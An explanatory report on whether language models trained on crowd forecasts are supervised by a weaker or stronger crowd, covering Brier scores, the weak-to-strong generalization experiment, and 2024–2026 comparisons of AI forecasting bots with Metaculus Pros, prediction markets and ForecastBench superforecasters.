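# When a forecasting model would be stronger than the human crowd supervising it

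## What it means for a crowd to supervise a stronger forecaster

Judgmental forecasting means estimating the probability of an event whose outcome nobody knows yet, usually when there is too little data to rely on a statistical model alone. People do it on public websites, in tournaments and on betting markets. Developers now also train large language models, the text-generating systems behind chatbots, to do it. This training requires a target for every question, a number that the model's answer should move towards. The obvious target is the actual outcome, but for some questions it won't be known for a very long time.

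In 2018, a user named Tamay asked on Metaculus, a forecasting site that anyone can join, whether the world's population will fall by at least 10% within some five-year span before 2100. The question is scheduled to resolve on 2 January 2100. It could resolve as Yes sooner if a large enough catastrophe occurs, but it can't resolve as No until the end of the century. In August 2025, the site showed a combined forecast of 35% from 398 people, with a range from 10% to 60%.

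A developer who wants to train on that question could use either an outcome label or a crowd label. The outcome label is the resolved answer, 1 for Yes or 0 for No, and it may not arrive until 2100. The crowd label uses a crowd forecast (one probability combined from many people's forecasts) instead of the answer, and it is available today, at 0.35. For jzima's 2017 question, *Will humans go extinct before 2100?*, which about 1,700 forecasters put at 1%, nobody would be left to record a Yes.

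Some researchers already train models on crowd forecasts. In *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting*, Levy (2025) trained small models on the 512 yes-or-no questions with the highest trading volume on Polymarket, a market where people bet real money on events, using the current price as the right answer. In *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models*, Lee, Yang and colleagues (2025) argue more generally that a market forecast made some time after the question date can be used in place of an outcome that hasn't happened yet or isn't recorded in any database.

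Training on crowd forecasts avoids the noise in outcome labels as well as the delay. In Levy's example, a model that answers 1/6 when asked whether a die will land on six is exactly right, but the outcome label pulls it towards 0 or 1, depending on the roll. Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) accept that noise in *Future-as-Label*, where they wait for events to resolve and train on the outcomes alone. This is practical as long as the questions resolve soon.

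### How many forecasts become one

The simplest way to combine forecasts is to take the median, the middle value when they are sorted. Metaculus does this for its Community Prediction, giving recent forecasts more weight and leaving out automated forecasters by default. In the site's example, Alex says 80% and Bailey says 60%, so the community forecast is 70%. When Cedar joins at 20%, the median drops to 60%. Bailey then withdraws and it drops to 50%, so the community forecast has fallen 20 points although no one has revised their forecast.

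A weighted average counts some people's forecasts more than others'. Until November 2024, Metaculus published one that weighted people by their past accuracy and then extremised the result, pushing it away from 50% to correct for common human biases.

In a prediction market, trading combines the crowd's forecasts, so nobody has to do it separately. A Yes share pays 100 cents if the event happens and nothing if it does not, so, as Levy explains, a price of 35 cents can be read as a probability of 35%. Anyone who thinks that is too low has a reason to buy, and buying pushes the price up. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026) cites evidence that such prices often match or beat polls on identical questions. It also cites the caveat that when traders hold different beliefs, the price need not equal a probability in any simple sense.

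All of these methods work for roughly the same reason. People bring separate information and biases, and the biases tend to cancel unless the whole group leans the same way, so a crowd can forecast much better than its members. The effect is not limited to humans. *Two Heads Are Better Than One* (2026) tested 1,121 pairs of language models that were each weaker than the best model in their comparison group, and found substantial evidence that combining weaker forecasters can beat a stronger one. A model that forecasts better than a crowd's typical member may therefore still forecast worse than the crowd.

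Who is in the crowd matters at least as much as how their answers are combined, and researchers use "crowd" for four rather different groups.

The general public is the least selective crowd. For *ForecastBench* (2024), a benchmark that continually tests AI systems on new questions, researchers recruited 500 people through Facebook and the survey site Prolific, gave each of them 20 random questions and took the median answer. A forecasting platform's community differs because its members chose to join. Metaculus' *Less Noise, More Truth* describes a feedback loop in which members explain their reasoning, learn from one another and refine their estimates over time.

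Some forecasters are selected for skill. A superforecaster is a person with a long record of unusually accurate forecasts. The term comes from the Good Judgment Project, which recruited thousands of volunteers for a tournament that IARPA, a US intelligence research agency, began in 2011. *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity* (2014) calls the project the clear winner among the competing teams. *ForecastBench* enlisted 39 superforecasters, who could read one another's forecasts and reasons and revise their own. Metaculus hires top forecasters, known as Pro forecasters, as a human benchmark for AI systems.

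A liquid market has many traders and a lot of money at stake. Anyone may trade, just as anyone may join a forecasting platform, but traders who are wrong lose money. Lee and colleagues warn that prices can be noisy when a market has few participants, and Levy guards against this by choosing the highest-volume questions.

### What the Brier score measures

The Brier score is the usual measure of accuracy for all these crowds and for models. It is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, averaged over the questions, so lower is better. *AIA Forecaster* (2025), the technical report on an AI forecasting system, points out that someone who answers 50% to everything scores 0.25. Lee and colleagues report that on *ForecastBench* in 2024, the public's median scored 0.121 and the superforecasters' median 0.096. The choice of aggregation method can make a much smaller difference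 than the gap between those two groups. On questions that resolved in 2021, Metaculus gives 0.107 for its elaborate weighted forecast and 0.108 for the plain community one.

A Brier score mixes the forecaster's skill with the difficulty of the question, and a little algebra separates them. Let p be the best probability available at the time of the forecast, and let f be the forecast. With probability p the event happens and the score is (1 − f)². With probability 1 − p it does not happen and the score is f². The expected score is therefore

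p(1 − f)² + (1 − p)f² = p − 2pf + f² = p(1 − p) + (f − p)²

The first term, p(1 − p), depends only on the event's probability, so skill can't reduce it. It is largest for a fair coin, where it equals 0.25. The second term is the squared distance between the forecast and p, and only this term reflects skill. It is zero only when f equals p, so forecasters do best by reporting what they believe. Statisticians call a scoring rule with that property proper. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* gives an example of a rule that lacks it, in which forecasters are awarded the probability they gave to the correct outcome. Under that rule, a person who believed the probability was 25% would do best to answer 0%.

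The value of p depends on the information available to the forecaster. With better information, p is on average closer to 0 or 1, which makes the first term smaller. Nobody observes p directly, which is why Lee and colleagues call it the hidden probability.

Suppose, purely for illustration, that the population in the earlier question has a 25% chance of collapsing. The first term is then 0.1875 for everyone. The crowd's forecast of 35% adds 0.01, for an expected score of 0.1975, and a model's forecast of 30% adds 0.0025, for an expected score of 0.19. The model is therefore the better forecaster by 0.0075. But if the population does collapse, the crowd gets the better score, 0.4225 against the model's 0.49. The average difference would reach twice its standard error, a common rough threshold for telling skill from luck, only after a little over 130 independent questions of the same sort.

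The same arithmetic shows an advantage of crowd labels. If p is 25%, the outcome label has an expected squared error of 0.1875, while a crowd label ten points too high has a squared error of 0.01. That advantage shrinks as similar questions accumulate, because averaging reduces the luck in outcomes but doesn't remove a bias the crowd labels share. After about 19 such questions, the average outcome would be as close to 25% as a crowd that was always ten points too high, and with more questions the outcomes would be better training labels. Lee and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from a simple probabilistic model of how events unfold. They find that market forecasts suit questions with few precedents, such as whether the world's population will fall by ten percent within five years, and that outcomes suit questions with many.

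### The weak-to-strong experiment

So far this report has treated the crowd only as a cheap, early source of labels. The phrase "weak supervision of a strong model", which comes from an experiment at OpenAI, also implies that the supervisor is less capable than the model. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) asked how people could train future AI systems more capable than themselves. No such systems were available to study, so the researchers used a small language model in place of the human supervisor.

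They began by training the small model on the true answers to a task and having it label a fresh set of examples. This was the weak supervisor, and its labels contained its mistakes. Next they trained a much larger model, the strong student, on those labels. Last, they trained another copy of the large model on true answers. The accuracy of that copy served as the ceiling, an estimate of the best the large model could do. The performance gap recovered, or PGR, relates the three results:

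PGR = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

If the supervisor is right 60% of the time and the ceiling is 80%, a student that is right 70% of the time has a PGR of 0.5. A student that copies its supervisor, including its errors, has a PGR of 0, and one that reaches the ceiling has a PGR of 1.

Training rewards the student for agreeing with flawed labels, so it is not obvious that the number should ever be above zero. Burns and colleagues suggest that a large model has already learned most of what a task requires from its earlier training on text. The labels then only have to indicate which task the trainers want, so a few mistakes need not matter much.

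This worked rather well on 22 standard language tasks, where a GPT-4 model trained on the labels of a model at about GPT-2's level typically recovered around half of the gap. The researchers also tried adding a term to the training objective that rewarded the student for confidence in its own answers, even when they contradicted the labels. For the widest difference in size between supervisor and student, this raised the median PGR from about 25% to nearly 80%. On chess puzzles, PGR was above 40% when the two models were close in size but near zero with the smallest supervisors.

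The weakest results came from reward modelling, where the model predicts which of two chatbot answers a person would prefer. This is also the task closest to how companies use human judgments to train chatbots. The PGR was usually about 10% and almost never exceeded 20%. Further training on the text of the conversations helped, and combining it with stopping at the ideal moment raised the PGR to between 30% and 40%, but finding that moment required the true answers.

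Later work has confirmed the basic effect but hasn't made it reliable. EleutherAI, an open research group, found a positive PGR on 21 language datasets with much smaller public models, but most of its attempts to increase the effect failed. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, tested the effect on human preferences between chat answers. Two of the researchers spent a week tuning existing methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. A team of AI agents then reached 0.97 in five days, again with small models. When the researchers applied one of the agents' best methods to a production-scale model, the improvement was too small to distinguish from noise. The agents could also check their PGR against the true answers as often as they liked, which a developer can't do with questions that resolve in 2100.

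A further difficulty, according to Burns and colleagues, is that future models will probably be very good at predicting what people think, so copying a human supervisor may be easier for them than copying a small model was for GPT-4. Many crowd forecasts are also on public web pages, and *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) warns that a system with access to a market's forecast can simply repeat it.

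### The assumption about who is stronger

In forecasting, the crowd is the supervisor, the model trained on crowd labels is the student, and the same model trained on outcome labels is the ceiling. The formula still works with Brier scores, where lower is better, because both differences change sign. However, it is less certain who is stronger. Burns and colleagues built the difference in ability into their experiment by choosing a small model and a large one, but nobody has done this for a language model and a few hundred people on Metaculus.

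Calling this supervision "weak-to-strong" therefore assumes that the model at its best has better expected accuracy than the crowd on a stated set of questions, with stated information and timing. If both work from the same information, this means the crowd's forecasts are further from p, in average squared distance, than the model's would be.

If the crowd forecasts better than the model, training the model on the crowd's forecasts is ordinary teaching. A model that reproduces those forecasts exactly has then learned everything the crowd could teach it, whereas with a weaker crowd the same result would mean it had recovered none of the performance gap, in the sense of Burns and colleagues. When the two are nearly level, performance gap recovered (PGR) is not very informative because its denominator is close to zero. Levy explicitly treats the market as the better forecaster. He takes market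 prices to be the most accurate calibrated forecasts available and scores his models by how close they come to those prices, so a model better than the market would get a lower score for differing from it. Lee and colleagues hope for models that overtake the market, but think this is hard to achieve if the market's forecasts are the only labels.

The same model can be stronger than one group of human forecasters and weaker than another. *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (2025) compared leading models with people on 464 Metaculus questions. The models' scores appeared to surpass those of the human crowd but were significantly worse than those of a group of experts. On those figures, a developer in mid-2025 could have given the same model a weaker or a stronger supervisor, depending on whose forecasts went into the label.

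There are roughly three views on how human and AI forecasters now compare. One is that human forecasters, at least selected ones and those in deep markets, are still as good as the best AI systems or better. Another is that AI systems have caught up or moved ahead. *AIA Forecaster*, for example, describes its system as indistinguishable from superforecasters. The third is that models can cover far more questions and update far more often than people can, but don't judge any one question better than a good crowd would.

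## The case that human forecasters are still at least as good

The best evidence for this view comes from Metaculus, whose Pro forecasters have competed against forecasting bots six times since the third quarter of 2024 and scored better every time. A forecasting bot is a language model that a developer has equipped with search, prompts and a way of combining several answers, so it can submit forecasts automatically. In February, Metaculus (2026) renamed the series FutureEval and stated that humans still outperformed AI models. It projected that AI systems could pass the site's wider community by April 2026 and the Pros by mid-2027.

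### Ten Pros against ten bots

In spring 2026, 173 bots forecast 297 questions about events in the first months of the year, such as how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in the first quarter. Ten Pros answered 99 of the same questions. Metaculus hid the Pros' forecasts so that the bots couldn't copy them. It then ranked the bots on the questions the Pros had not answered and made the top ten into a team. This kept bots from getting onto the team through luck on the 99 questions used to compare the teams. On yes-or-no questions, each team's forecast was the median of its members' forecasts.

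The bots and the Pros worked under different conditions. In the second quarter of 2025, the bots had two hours to answer each question, while the Pros had two days and could see one another's forecasts and discuss them in the comments. The Pros had also practised together for several seasons and used AI tools to speed up their research, though those whom Metaculus asked thought that learning to work as a team had helped more.

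Metaculus compares the teams with a head-to-head score, which uses logarithms where the Brier score uses squares. On a yes-or-no question it is

100 × ln(b / h)

where b is the probability the bot team gave to what actually happened and h is the probability the Pros gave to it. Zero means the teams did equally well, and a negative score means the Pros did better. Suppose the Pros say 80% and the event happens. If the bots said 65%, they score about −21. If they said 79%, they score about −1.3.

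These are the results for all six seasons, the last of them from Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*.

| Season | Bot team's average score | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1 |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| Q2 2025 | −20.03 | −28.63 to −11.41 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | roughly −6.5 to 6, inferred from p = 0.935 |

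A confidence interval is roughly the range of true averages that fit the data. In three of the first four seasons, the whole interval is below zero, so the Pros' lead was very unlikely to be luck. But in those seasons the Pros were competing against models that are now old. In the second quarter of 2025, the best model was OpenAI's o3, which most bot makers didn't use because it cost too much. In spring 2026, Metaculus's own leading bots ran on GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

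The spring 2026 interval doesn't overlap with the one from a year earlier, so the bots almost certainly gained on the Pros. Who was ahead by then is less clear, because the 2026 interval runs from a Pro lead of nearly five points to a bot lead of more than two. Five points is about the difference between saying 80% and saying 76% when the event happens. The Pros had the better score on 64% of the questions, but the bots won many of theirs by larger margins, so the averages were almost level. Metaculus warns against calling this a tie, because 99 questions are too few to establish that the difference is zero.

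There are also too few questions to establish that it isn't. If scores vary from question to question as much as they did in the spring, it would take roughly 850 questions for a true gap of 1.25 points to reach twice its standard error.

The summer result looks even closer. The p-value of 0.935 means that if the two teams were equally accurate, luck alone would produce a gap at least this big about 94% of the time. But that p-value also implies a wider interval than the spring one, so a real difference in either direction is harder to rule out, even though the average is nearer to zero. There is also no good evidence that the bots improved between the two seasons, since Wilson gives a p-value of 0.784 for that change.

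Someone who favours human forecasters could reply that the Pros have won six times out of six. That record would be surprising if the teams had been evenly matched throughout, but nobody thinks they were evenly matched in 2025. Only the last two seasons involved models at all like current ones, and a team with no real advantage would win both a quarter of the time.

The individual rankings look better for the humans. In the second quarter of 2025, all ten Pros finished above every bot. In spring 2026, nine of the ten did, and the tenth finished behind two bots. In summer 2026, four Pros finished above every bot, and Pros took six of the top ten places.

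I would not be right to read these rankings as ten separate victories.

 

Metaculus treats the team comparison as more rigorous than the individual ranking because the more individuals are ranked, the more of them finish in the wrong place by luck. The ranking is also based on total points, so it penalises bots that skip questions. In spring, the bot Preseen-Chestnut averaged more points per question than six of the ten Pros, but it answered only 71 questions and came 15th. In September 2026, AI systems took first, second and fifth place in the Metaculus Cup, a separate tournament with hundreds of entrants, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*.

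The bots do better as a team partly because combining forecasts helps them, as it helps people. In spring, the top bot alone scored −4.51 against the Pro team, while teams of two to ten bots scored around −2. Adding weaker bots then made the team worse, and in summer a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08. A developer's single model may therefore be further behind the Pros than the near-level team scores suggest.

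### Models against market prices

Few questions get forecasts from ten Pros. Market prices are much easier to obtain as training labels, and some recent studies have found that models do considerably worse than market prices.

Douven (2026), in *Wisdom of LLM Crowds*, asked 15 language models about 208 questions from Manifold, a market where people bet play money. Each question had attracted at least 75 traders. Douven told the models to think briefly and answer only from what they had learned in training. The average of their forecasts had a Brier score of 0.266, against 0.098 for the market's closing prices.

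Closing prices have an unfair advantage over the models because traders can keep learning until the question closes. Douven instead looked up the market price at each model's training cutoff, the date when its training data ends. At the latest cutoff, August 2025, the market's Brier score was 0.132, still about half the models' average. Each model also did worse than the market at that model's own cutoff, by a factor of 1.61 to 2.64.

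Douven's explanation is that a market keeps pooling knowledge scattered among many people. Traders pick questions they know something about, bet repeatedly, and react to news and to one another, whereas each model answered once, on its own. He thinks this also explains why Schoenegger and colleagues found in 2024 that the median of 12 language models was about as accurate as a crowd of 925 people. The crowd were volunteers who forecast at a single point in time, which is much closer to what the models did.

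This is plausible, but the experiment doesn't separate the effect of pooling knowledge from the effect of having access to it. A trader in August 2025 could read that day's news, while a model with an August 2025 cutoff had only what it learned in training. The models seem to have had very little relevant information, because answering 50% to every question would have scored 0.25, better than their average.

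The August 2025 comparison also has a problem. About three quarters of the questions had already resolved by then, so their "matched" price was just the closing price. The GPT-5.4 comparison mostly avoids this, since only 27 of the 208 questions had resolved by the model's September 2024 cutoff. The market still did much better, scoring 0.204 against 0.347 for GPT-5.4.

Old models are only part of the explanation. Five of the fifteen were small models that run on an ordinary computer, and the oldest had a cutoff of March 2023. But the others included GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, and even the best single model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, scored only 0.273. The ban on searching probably matters more. Douven's result is good evidence that a model working from memory is a worse forecaster than an active market, but it is little evidence about the bots in the Metaculus tournaments, which read the news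 before they answer.

*Can LLMs Predict the Future?* has the same limitation. It gave six Claude and Qwen models only the text of 3,000 Polymarket questions. On questions that resolved after late June 2025, the four Claude models scored between 0.183 and 0.192 (lower is better). Always predicting the overall frequency of Yes would have scored about 0.216. That is a small improvement for a leading model, and Claude Opus 4.6 did slightly worse than the older Opus 4.1. The paper did not compare the models with market prices, so we can't tell from these results whether the market was better.

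Jia, Zhou and colleagues (2026) did make that comparison in *Unlocking the Forecasting Economy*, though not with language models. They trained nine statistical models on records of Polymarket trades to predict how each market would resolve. The latest price had a Brier score of 0.162. The best model, a small neural network of a type from the 1980s, scored 0.173, and a 2026 model for tabular data scored 0.261. The test covered only 18 markets, and the interval for the best model (0.134 to 0.213) lies within the interval for the price (0.099 to 0.231).

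Their work on basketball is more convincing because it uses far more data. Across 1,136 contracts on NBA games in the 2026 season, pregame prices closely matched how often teams won. Jia and colleagues then trained a model to correct the price using recent price moves, trading volume and traders' activity. The model didn't make the probabilities more accurate, and a betting strategy based on it lost money in 2026. This suggests that the price already reflects most of the useful information in its trading history. A language model might still improve on the price by using other information, such as injury reports.

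The 2026 football World Cup provides some evidence about language models and sports betting. Researchers at Trinity College Dublin collected match probabilities from fans and AI agents and scored both against the betting odds. Partway through the tournament, the AI agents averaged −158 points and the fans −725, according to The Scientist's *AI and Humans Duel to Predict World Cup Outcomes*. Both scored worse than the odds, but the AI agents were much closer. Betting odds also draw on sophisticated statistical models, so they are not a purely human forecast.

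Some people seem to make money by using AI to bet against markets. Hindustan Times reports that FutureSearch, an AI forecasting company, had made 6% since June on a $100,000 portfolio at Kalshi, a real-money prediction market, by betting where its AI disagreed with the price. That result is hard to reconcile with the claim that no model can improve on a market, but it covers only a few months at one successful company, and newspapers are less likely to report on people who lose money this way.

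### Restraint after dramatic news

Good Judgment Inc., which grew out of the Good Judgment Project, sells superforecasters' forecasts, so it has a commercial interest in human forecasters staying ahead. Its *Not So Fast* replies to the July 2026 claim in the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. Its positive argument for human forecasters is that skilled people know when not to react to the news.

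Good Judgment's main example is the collapse of Silicon Valley Bank in March 2023. Futures traders swung sharply towards expecting the US Federal Reserve to stop raising interest rates. Superforecasters barely changed their forecasts because the Fed had given no sign of changing course, and it raised rates again that month. Good Judgment's other example is from September 2025, when the Fed cut rates. Superforecasters had given a cut a 100% chance, while the market was in the low 90s and an AI system dipped below 90%.

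The Financial Times tested that AI system against the market and superforecasters on Fed decisions from November 2024 onwards. The system did about as well as the market, and its explanations showed that it relied heavily on market prices. Good Judgment concludes that an AI that relies on the market this way can't avoid the market's overreactions, because its forecasts will move whenever the market moves.

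This is a good objection to that particular system, but it doesn't apply to a model that is never given the price. Developers can also encourage restraint directly. In the standard prompt for its own bots, Metaculus writes that good forecasters put extra weight on the status quo because the world usually changes slowly. Two examples aren't enough to show whether models overreact to dramatic news more than superforecasters do, but researchers could measure this.

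The September 2025 example is especially weak. When the event happens, a forecast of 100% has a Brier score of 0 and a forecast of 92% scores 0.0064, so the superforecasters gained very little. If the true chance of a cut was 92%, the market's forecast was the better one, yet the superforecasters would still have got the better score 92 times out of 100. The bank collapse is more impressive because the disagreement was larger, but it is one event, and Good Judgment chose it afterwards. The company says superforecasters have consistently beaten the market on Fed decisions, but it doesn't give the scores.

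If Good Judgment is right, the choice of crowd matters a lot for training. A model trained on market prices from the week of the bank collapse would learn to overreact, whereas superforecasters' forecasts from that week would train it not to. The case for humans also rests on two claims that are in some tension, because Douven treats an active market as an especially demanding human benchmark, while Good Judgment says that a small, selected group regularly outperforms such a market.

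Good Judgment adds that language models have not matched superforecasters in its client work, though it admits that the sample is small. It also cites Metaculus's statement that the Pros had won every season "by a large margin". That was roughly true up to mid-2025, but not in the two seasons since. To settle the question, it proposes a continuing public contest in which people and models can both update their forecasts, on questions that decision-makers have nominated and over a range of time horizons.

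## The case that AI systems have caught up or moved ahead

In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which runs ForecastBench, announced that several AI systems had probably reached parity with superforecasters on the benchmark. It said the results fitted parity better than a lead for AI. Scott Alexander, a blogger who has followed forecasting for years, goes further than FRI. In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, published on Astral Codex Ten that month, he judged the best bots and the best people too close to tell apart, with bots perhaps slightly better in finance and people slightly better elsewhere. In a later post, *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, he wrote that AI forecasters "now equal or beat top human performance" on traditional questions.

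Showing that AI systems equal human forecasters takes different evidence from showing that they beat them, and both claims depend on which people the systems are compared with. There is strong evidence that the best systems forecast better than the general public, fairly good evidence that they are close to elite forecasters, and weak evidence that they are ahead of elite forecasters.

### Comparing forecasters who answered different questions

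*How well can large language models predict the future?* (Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, October 2025) explains how ForecastBench works. Every two weeks, FRI issues 500 yes-or-no questions. Half are dataset questions, such as whether the Philippines will have more riots in a given month than its recent average, and are generated automatically from time series. The other half are market questions, such as whether a human will set foot on Mars by 2030, and come from prediction markets and forecasting platforms.

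ForecastBench is more trustworthy than most earlier claims of parity because nobody knows the answers when the systems forecast. Earlier claims usually relied on backtesting, where researchers ask a model about events that have already happened and try to keep the answers from it. *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026), a review of Metaculus's own analyses and about 80 outside sources, describes a backtest in which a system scored 0.0934 on 177 old Metaculus questions and the human crowd scored 0.0952 (lower is better). The system beat the crowd only after a statistical correction that the crowd's forecasts didn't get, and the result did not hold up on another set of questions.

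The difficulty with ForecastBench is that the people and the leading systems have never answered the same questions. The superforecasters gave their forecasts in July 2024, before the current systems existed. If the 2026 questions are harder, a system could forecast just as well as the superforecasters and still get a worse Brier score. FRI therefore subtracts an estimate of each question's difficulty:

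adjusted score = (forecast − outcome)² − difficulty

A market question's difficulty is the squared error of the market price on the day the forecasts are due. Suppose the market price is 70%, a forecaster gives 80%, and the event happens. The market's squared error is 0.09 and the forecaster's is 0.04, so the adjusted score is −0.05. Lower is better, and zero means the forecaster did as well as the market.

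Dataset questions have no market price, so FRI estimates their difficulty from how well everyone did on them. It treats each squared error as the sum of one number for the forecaster and one for the question, then finds the numbers that best fit all the results. Suppose the superforecasters beat an old model by 0.02 on questions from 2024, and a new model beats the same old model by 0.02 on questions from 2025. The method then rates the new model and the superforecasters as equal, even though they answered none of the same questions.

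This only works if the old model was as good in 2025 as in 2024, but its knowledge goes out of date, which makes newer models look better by comparison. To limit the problem, FRI stops using a model to estimate difficulty once it is more than a year past its training cutoff.

*The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), an independent audit of the benchmark, reports that in FRI's simulations the rankings this method produced had a correlation of 0.91 with the true ones, compared with 0.64 for ordinary Brier scores. Dominus also checked whether the superforecasters had been lucky in their mix of lopsided and uncertain markets. Correcting for the mix moved their adjusted score on market questions from −0.0173 to −0.0179, a negligible change, so the adjustment seems to work reasonably well, at least for market questions.

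### Better than the public

In 2024, superforecasters came first on ForecastBench and the public's median forecast came second, ahead of every language model. By October 2025 the public had dropped to 22nd. The best model at that point, OpenAI's GPT-4.5, had a difficulty-adjusted Brier score of 0.101, compared with 0.131 for GPT-4, released two years earlier.

GPT-4.5 got part of its result by repeating the market prices in its prompt, but the human forecasters' questions came with market prices too. The public's forecasts date from 2024, but there is little reason to think ordinary people have become much better at forecasting since. AI agents also did better than football fans in the World Cup project that The Scientist reported on.

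Crowd labels from a survey of the general public would therefore be weak supervision, less accurate than the model's own forecasts, at least on short-term questions like these.

### Level with superforecasters

In October 2025 the superforecasters scored 0.081, still 0.02 ahead of GPT-4.5. Bastani and colleagues estimated that the best models were improving by 0.016 a year and projected that they would match the superforecasters in November 2026, with an interval from December 2025 to January 2028. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) reports later dates from an FRI survey published in February 2026. The median superforecaster thought AI would beat the benchmark's superforecasters by 2028, the median expert by 2030 and the median member of the public by 2033.

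The top system in FRI's July 2026 announcement came from Cassi AI. It breaks each question into smaller ones, searches for recent information and has several models forecast. Another model then reads their reasoning and produces a final probability. Systems from xAI and Google DeepMind were also statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters.

"Indistinguishable" refers to a test of whether each system was exactly as accurate as the superforecasters. The test was one-sided, meaning it counts only gaps in one direction, and the p-values were 0.41 for Cassi's system, 0.16 and 0.15 for xAI's entries, and 0.14 for Google DeepMind's. None is low enough to rule out luck.

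As with the Pros and the bots, this doesn't show that the system and the superforecasters are equal. Under the usual normal approximation, a one-sided p-value of 0.15 corresponds to a gap of about one standard error. The gap seems to favour the superforecasters, since the p-values are smaller for the lower-ranked systems. The 95% interval would then run from almost one standard error in the system's favour to three in the superforecasters' favour. That range includes equality, but it also includes a human lead three times as large as the one FRI measured. To show that the two were level, FRI would have to choose a difference too small to matter and find that the whole interval lay within it.

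In Dominus's figures for market questions, Cassi's system had an adjusted score of −0.0220 and the superforecasters had −0.0173, so Cassi was ahead by 0.0047. The 95% interval around the superforecasters' score extends about 0.017 in each direction, which is much more than Cassi's lead and nearly as much as the superforecasters' lead over GPT-4.5 in 2025.

That interval is so wide because half of the superforecasters' overall score comes from only 57 resolved market questions. The other half comes from 521 resolved dataset questions. Even if AI companies enter more systems and answer thousands more questions, the human score will not become any more certain.

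Entering more systems also makes it more likely that one will rank first by luck. Superforecasters raised this concern in the FRI survey, and by August 2026 ForecastBench had tested 527 forecasters. Dominus argues that it is fair to test Cassi's system on its own because FRI had singled it out weeks earlier. But FRI singled it out because it topped the leaderboard, and most of the results in Dominus's test are probably the same ones that put it there. The system's true accuracy is therefore likely to be a little worse than its score.

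The leaderboard can also be misleading. FRI now publishes an index on which 100 is perfect and always answering 50% scores 50. On market questions, the superforecasters' index fell from 80.3 in April to 75.6 in August, and an AI system first moved ahead of them on 29 June. The superforecasters' forecasts hadn't changed. Their index fell because it includes the average difficulty of all the market questions, which had become harder.

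Good Judgment's main objection is that the human forecasts are two years old. It describes them as a snapshot of people who worked largely alone and updated very little. The forecasters could see one another's reasoning, but they submitted forecasts for only one date. Good Judgment says superforecasters normally work in teams and keep updating, and it cites randomised trials from the Good Judgment Project in which teams consistently did better than individuals.

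FRI accepts part of this. Its first caveat is the 2024 baseline, and it says its comparison relies on an extrapolation that becomes less reliable over time.

The age of the baseline matters more if superforecasters have improved since 2024. Their judgment may not have changed much in two years, but their tools have. *AI forecasting in 2026* cites an experiment with 991 people in which an assistant based on GPT-4 Turbo made human forecasts 24% to 28% more accurate. Superforecasters who use current models might well beat the 2024 baseline. Their crowd forecast would then be a better label, but it would already be partly based on the output of AI models.

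A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's October 2025 post complained that the benchmark is biased against AI. It compares one AI system with the median of a group of superforecasters, so the humans benefit from combining their forecasts. The complaint is fair if the question is whether AI can match a single superforecaster. But for training on crowd labels, the median is the right comparison because the model would learn from it.

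FRI plans to collect new superforecaster forecasts in autumn 2026 and does not appear to have published any results yet. I think the new round would be more useful than Good Judgment suggests, because people and current systems could answer the same questions and FRI would no longer need to extrapolate across two years. Good Judgment says that another round like the last one would only provide a newer baseline that would also go out of date. The new round still wouldn't measure how well superforecasters do when they work as a team for months.

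For now, ForecastBench supports only the claim that the best systems are close to what superforecasters achieved in July 2024 with one forecast per question. The Metaculus matches between Pros and bots make this claim more believable, because both sides answered the same questions in 2026 and their average scores were also nearly equal.

### Ahead of elite forecasters

The most striking evidence that AI systems have moved ahead is the Metaculus Cup of summer 2026, in which they finished first, second and fifth. No bot had won this open, seasonal tournament before, and in early July forecasters on Metaculus had given a bot a 15% chance of winning. Jeffrey Liang, who developed the winning bot, told The Economist (in an article republished by Hindustan Times) that he had spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on it.

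A Cup has about fifty questions, according to Astral Codex Ten, so luck can affect the results a lot. The spring 2026 match between Pros and bots had 99 questions, and its average was uncertain by about 3.6 points in either direction. With fifty questions that varied as much, the uncertainty would be about five points, four times the gap between the two teams that season. This estimate is rough because the Cup uses a different scoring system, but the Cup also ranks individuals, whose results tend to be noisier than those of teams.

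The rankings change a lot from season to season. Preseen, a forecasting start-up, came third in the spring Cup, but by early July its Preseen-Chestnut bot was 40th in the summer Cup. At that point, only two people and two AI systems from the spring top ten were also in the summer top ten.

Rankings also depend on participation. Forecasters earn the most points by being closest to the truth for longest, so anyone who joins late or skips questions falls behind. In the spring Cup, one of Metaculus's own bots ranked 33rd out of 1,130, in the top 3%. But only 54 forecasters had answered more than three quarters of the questions, and the bot ranked 33rd among them too, so most of the people it beat had left at least a quarter of the questions unanswered.

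This matters less for a bot that comes first, because it has also beaten everyone who took part fully. Liang's bot was leading a separate Metaculus tournament for AI systems when the Cup ended, so its win was probably not pure luck. Still, the Cup's entrants are not necessarily the world's best forecasters. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), whose author works with Preseen, describes such results as closer to exhibition matches than to stringent head-to-head tests. When Metaculus put its hired Pros against the best bots that summer, the Pros still did slightly better on average.

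Alexander's stronger claim also goes beyond his own estimate. In July he extended the trend for ordinary models on Metaculus's scale and added nine months of progress for specialised forecasting systems. This put the best AI at about 31 points and the Pros at 36. At a gain of 0.9 points a month, AI would reach parity around the end of the year. He noted that several people in the field thought nine months was too low, so parity may have come sooner. But he cites ForecastBench and the Metaculus Cup as evidence for "equal or beat", and neither establishes more than "equal".

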